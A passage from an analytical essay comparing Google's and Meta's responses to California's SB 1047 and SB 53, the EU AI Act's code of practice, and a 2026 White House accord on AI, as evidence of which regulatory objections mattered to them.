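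Meta's political spending is better evidence of its priorities than Sgro's polite sentence about SB 53, but it doesn't show which objection motivated it, because a company worried about liability, open source or conflicting state rules would want much the same legislators. The spending does show that Meta expected California to keep legislating and was not relying on Congress to prevent it.

### The European code of practice

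Europe is a clearer test because a single law covers the whole European Union, so fragmentation is hardly an issue. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Those duties began to apply in August 2025. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers could follow to show compliance.

Google signed the code and Meta refused. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced Google's decision on 30 July but said the company remained concerned that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, had written on 18 July that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" on AI, and that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond what the Act required.

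Even after refusing to sign, Meta still had to comply with the Act. It would have to show that it did so in some other way, and could expect closer questions from the Commission.

The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models and closely resembles parts of SB 1047. Signatories agree to write a safety framework, define risk levels, test their models and report serious incidents. They also commit not to proceed with a model unless they have judged the risks acceptable. Google therefore accepted in Europe a commitment much like the ban on release that California had proposed a year earlier.

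This has limited significance because the AI Act was already law, so Google was only choosing how to comply. Google also sets its own criteria for an acceptable risk under the code, although the Commission can question them, whereas a California court could have decided whether a risk was unreasonable under SB 1047. Even so, Google can't have thought that a duty to hold back a dangerous model was unworkable in principle. Its opposition to the bill more likely came from the forum, the possible damages or the wording.

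Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty resembles Sherman's about missing standards, and a patchwork of laws can't explain it. Meta objected to uncertain duties on model developers in California and again across the 27 countries of the European Union. This suggests that a single American law with similar duties would not have satisfied Meta either.

Europe's threshold gave Meta another reason for concern. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk", and so needs stricter safety measures, if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's figure. A new model trained with as much computing as Llama 3.1 405B would be well above the European threshold, but SB 1047 would not have covered it. The Act relaxes some duties for open-source models, but not for those that pose a systemic risk.

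Developers in Europe send their safety plans privately to regulators, as Senator Scott Wiener's office pointed out, while SB 53 requires developers to publish less detailed documents. A company that signs the European code and also operates in California therefore prepares two sets of documents about the same models. This is the kind of duplication that opponents of state laws complain about, but most of the content would be the same, and preempting California's law would not remove the European set.

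### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, exactly two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Google and Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, as did Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no one can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported.

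The promise of outside auditors is the part closest to the dispute over SB 1047, which would have required an audit every year. California's legislators removed audits from SB 53 to satisfy opponents. Neither Google nor Meta objects to audits in the reported passages of their 2024 letters, so accepting them two years later was not necessarily a reversal. But having signed, both companies will find it harder to argue that outside auditing of AI developers is impractical.

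The accord also avoids nearly everything else the two companies had complained about. It applies nationally, so it doesn't add to a patchwork of state laws, and a company that fails an audit faces no penalty or suit for damages. Because the accord has all these features, the companies' response to it can't show which mattered most to them. Their response to a binding federal law with the same contents would help distinguish an objection to state rules from an objection to enforceable ones, because a company that objected only to the patchwork would have no reason to oppose that law.
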